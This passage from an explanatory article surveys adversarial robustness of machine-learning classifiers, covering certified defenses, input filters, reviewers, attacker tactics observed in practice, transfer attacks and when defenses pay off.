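For the Twitter accounts, this protection barely reduces accuracy. For the home loans, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and a model that uses only the other five barely beats guessing. The guarantee also holds only if the list of changeable features is complete. In the card data, Kireev and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change only the type of card, the email domain and the type of device.

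Their other defenses train on simulated attacks and have no proof of robustness. Training with the same attack budget for every record worked well against attackers whose budget was also uniform. It helped little against profit-seeking attackers on the home loans, and some classifiers became more profitable to attack. Setting each record's training budget according to its value gave better protection against both kinds of attacker.

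### Reviewers and filters

The most direct way to keep inputs close to the data is to reject all others. In the earlier segment example, where the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 99x₂, an attacker can change the label of (1, 0) by moving it about 0.0101. Suppose a filter rejects every input with x₂ outside [−0.005, 0.005]. Changing x₂ can then lower the classifier's score by at most 0.495, so the attacker must also reduce x₁ from 1 to 0.495 to change the label. The certified distance rises to about 0.505, fifty times as far, and it covers every input the filter accepts.

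The filter also rejects inputs that no attacker has changed, including about 62% of the readings that the faulty sensor from the same example takes at (1, 0). Rejection may be acceptable for a payment, which a bank employee can check, but a self-driving car can't operate without images of the road. Rejecting inputs may also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service.

For photographs, no simple rule describes the natural inputs, so the filter would usually be another neural network. An attacker can then look for an input that fools both networks. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner defeated many published methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A filter can learn to recognize an attack method that never changes, but attackers who know the filter can adapt to it. A certificate would therefore have to prove, for every point within a stated distance, that the filter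 rejects the point or the classifier keeps its label. (A purifier changes odd inputs instead of rejecting them, so it has no such set of accepted inputs.)

Human reviewers reject different inputs. They would notice a line drawn across a digit but not faint noise, so they are best at stopping the large, visible changes that small norm balls leave out. But many systems exist because nobody has time to look at every input. Likewise, for text, a threat model that allows only ordinary-looking prompts is realistic only if something blocks the others.

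### What attackers have been seen to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the gap between research on adversarial attacks and practice, and cites abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. They also published screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of a 2021 anti-phishing competition.

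*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding for systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers usually can't see the gradients of such a system, and its operators don't intend outsiders to query it. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. But the paper's claim about real attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no new field evidence. Failing to find gradient attacks also doesn't establish that they don't occur, because a successful attack may go unnoticed and the altered input may not reveal how the attacker found it.

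Attackers without gradients are less likely to find the smallest changes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 away from a flat class boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross the boundary by changing each color value by about half a step out of 255, if the change is spread evenly. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 steps crosses it only 16% of the time, because most of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary.

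But an attacker who can query the model can search without gradients. Kireev and colleagues used only the classifier's score, and their search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could replace the gradient step in its attack with random changes. A certificate covers a change however the attacker finds it, so the search method matters less than whether the altered input stays close to the data. Simple tactics, such as misspelling words typical of spam, move inputs away from ordinary data.

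One simple attack stays exactly within the data distribution. In the test set attack, as Gilmer and colleagues call it, the attacker submits unaltered natural inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, this takes 20 attempts on average. Users of Not Hotdog, an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with ordinary pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. A robustness certificate doesn't prevent this attack, because the classifier mislabels the input before anyone alters it. Defenses that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make the attack easier.

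### Attacks on a model the attacker can't see

An attacker who can't query the target may build an attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue that attacks transfer better if they stay near the data manifold, because different networks are more likely to have similar boundaries there than farther away.

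For example, suppose two classifiers on the segment use the signs of x₁ − 0.1 + 99x₂ and x₁ − 0.1 − 99x₂, while the true label is still the sign of x₁. Moving (1, 0) down by 0.0092 fools the first classifier but makes the second more confident in the correct answer. Moving the input along the segment to (0.05, 0) fools both, but this move is about a hundred times as long.

Liu and colleagues put each attacked image through an operation that removes unnatural detail before the substitute network evaluates it, so a perturbation that the operation erases doesn't help the attacker. The operation can be as simple as resizing the image or reducing its number of color levels, or it can use a diffusion model. They report better transfer for 10 existing attack methods in 28 configurations, with 12 target networks. Their attack also changed the targets' internal features more than an earlier combination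 of methods did, by 99.8% for transformers and 32.9% for convolutional networks. These percentages compare the size of the change in the features, not how often the attacks succeed.

Attackers who can't see the target thus have a reason to favor changes that resemble natural variation, but they don't have to stay on the data manifold. The attacked image only has to stay within an ordinary norm budget, and an attack that still works after resizing doesn't necessarily produce a natural image. A certificate for the norm ball covers all these attacks, while one for natural inputs covers only those that end on the manifold.

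### Systems without an attacker

If nobody is trying to fool a classifier, most of its inputs come from the data distribution, apart from faults and natural shifts. Test accuracy then measures most of what matters, but it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search for the worst case may find it. A certificate for natural inputs could rule out such failures within the region it covers.

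Whether a defense is worthwhile may therefore depend on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that weights a network's error rates on unaltered and attacked inputs by how often each kind of input occurs. One defended network was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, although it was more robust than the undefended network.
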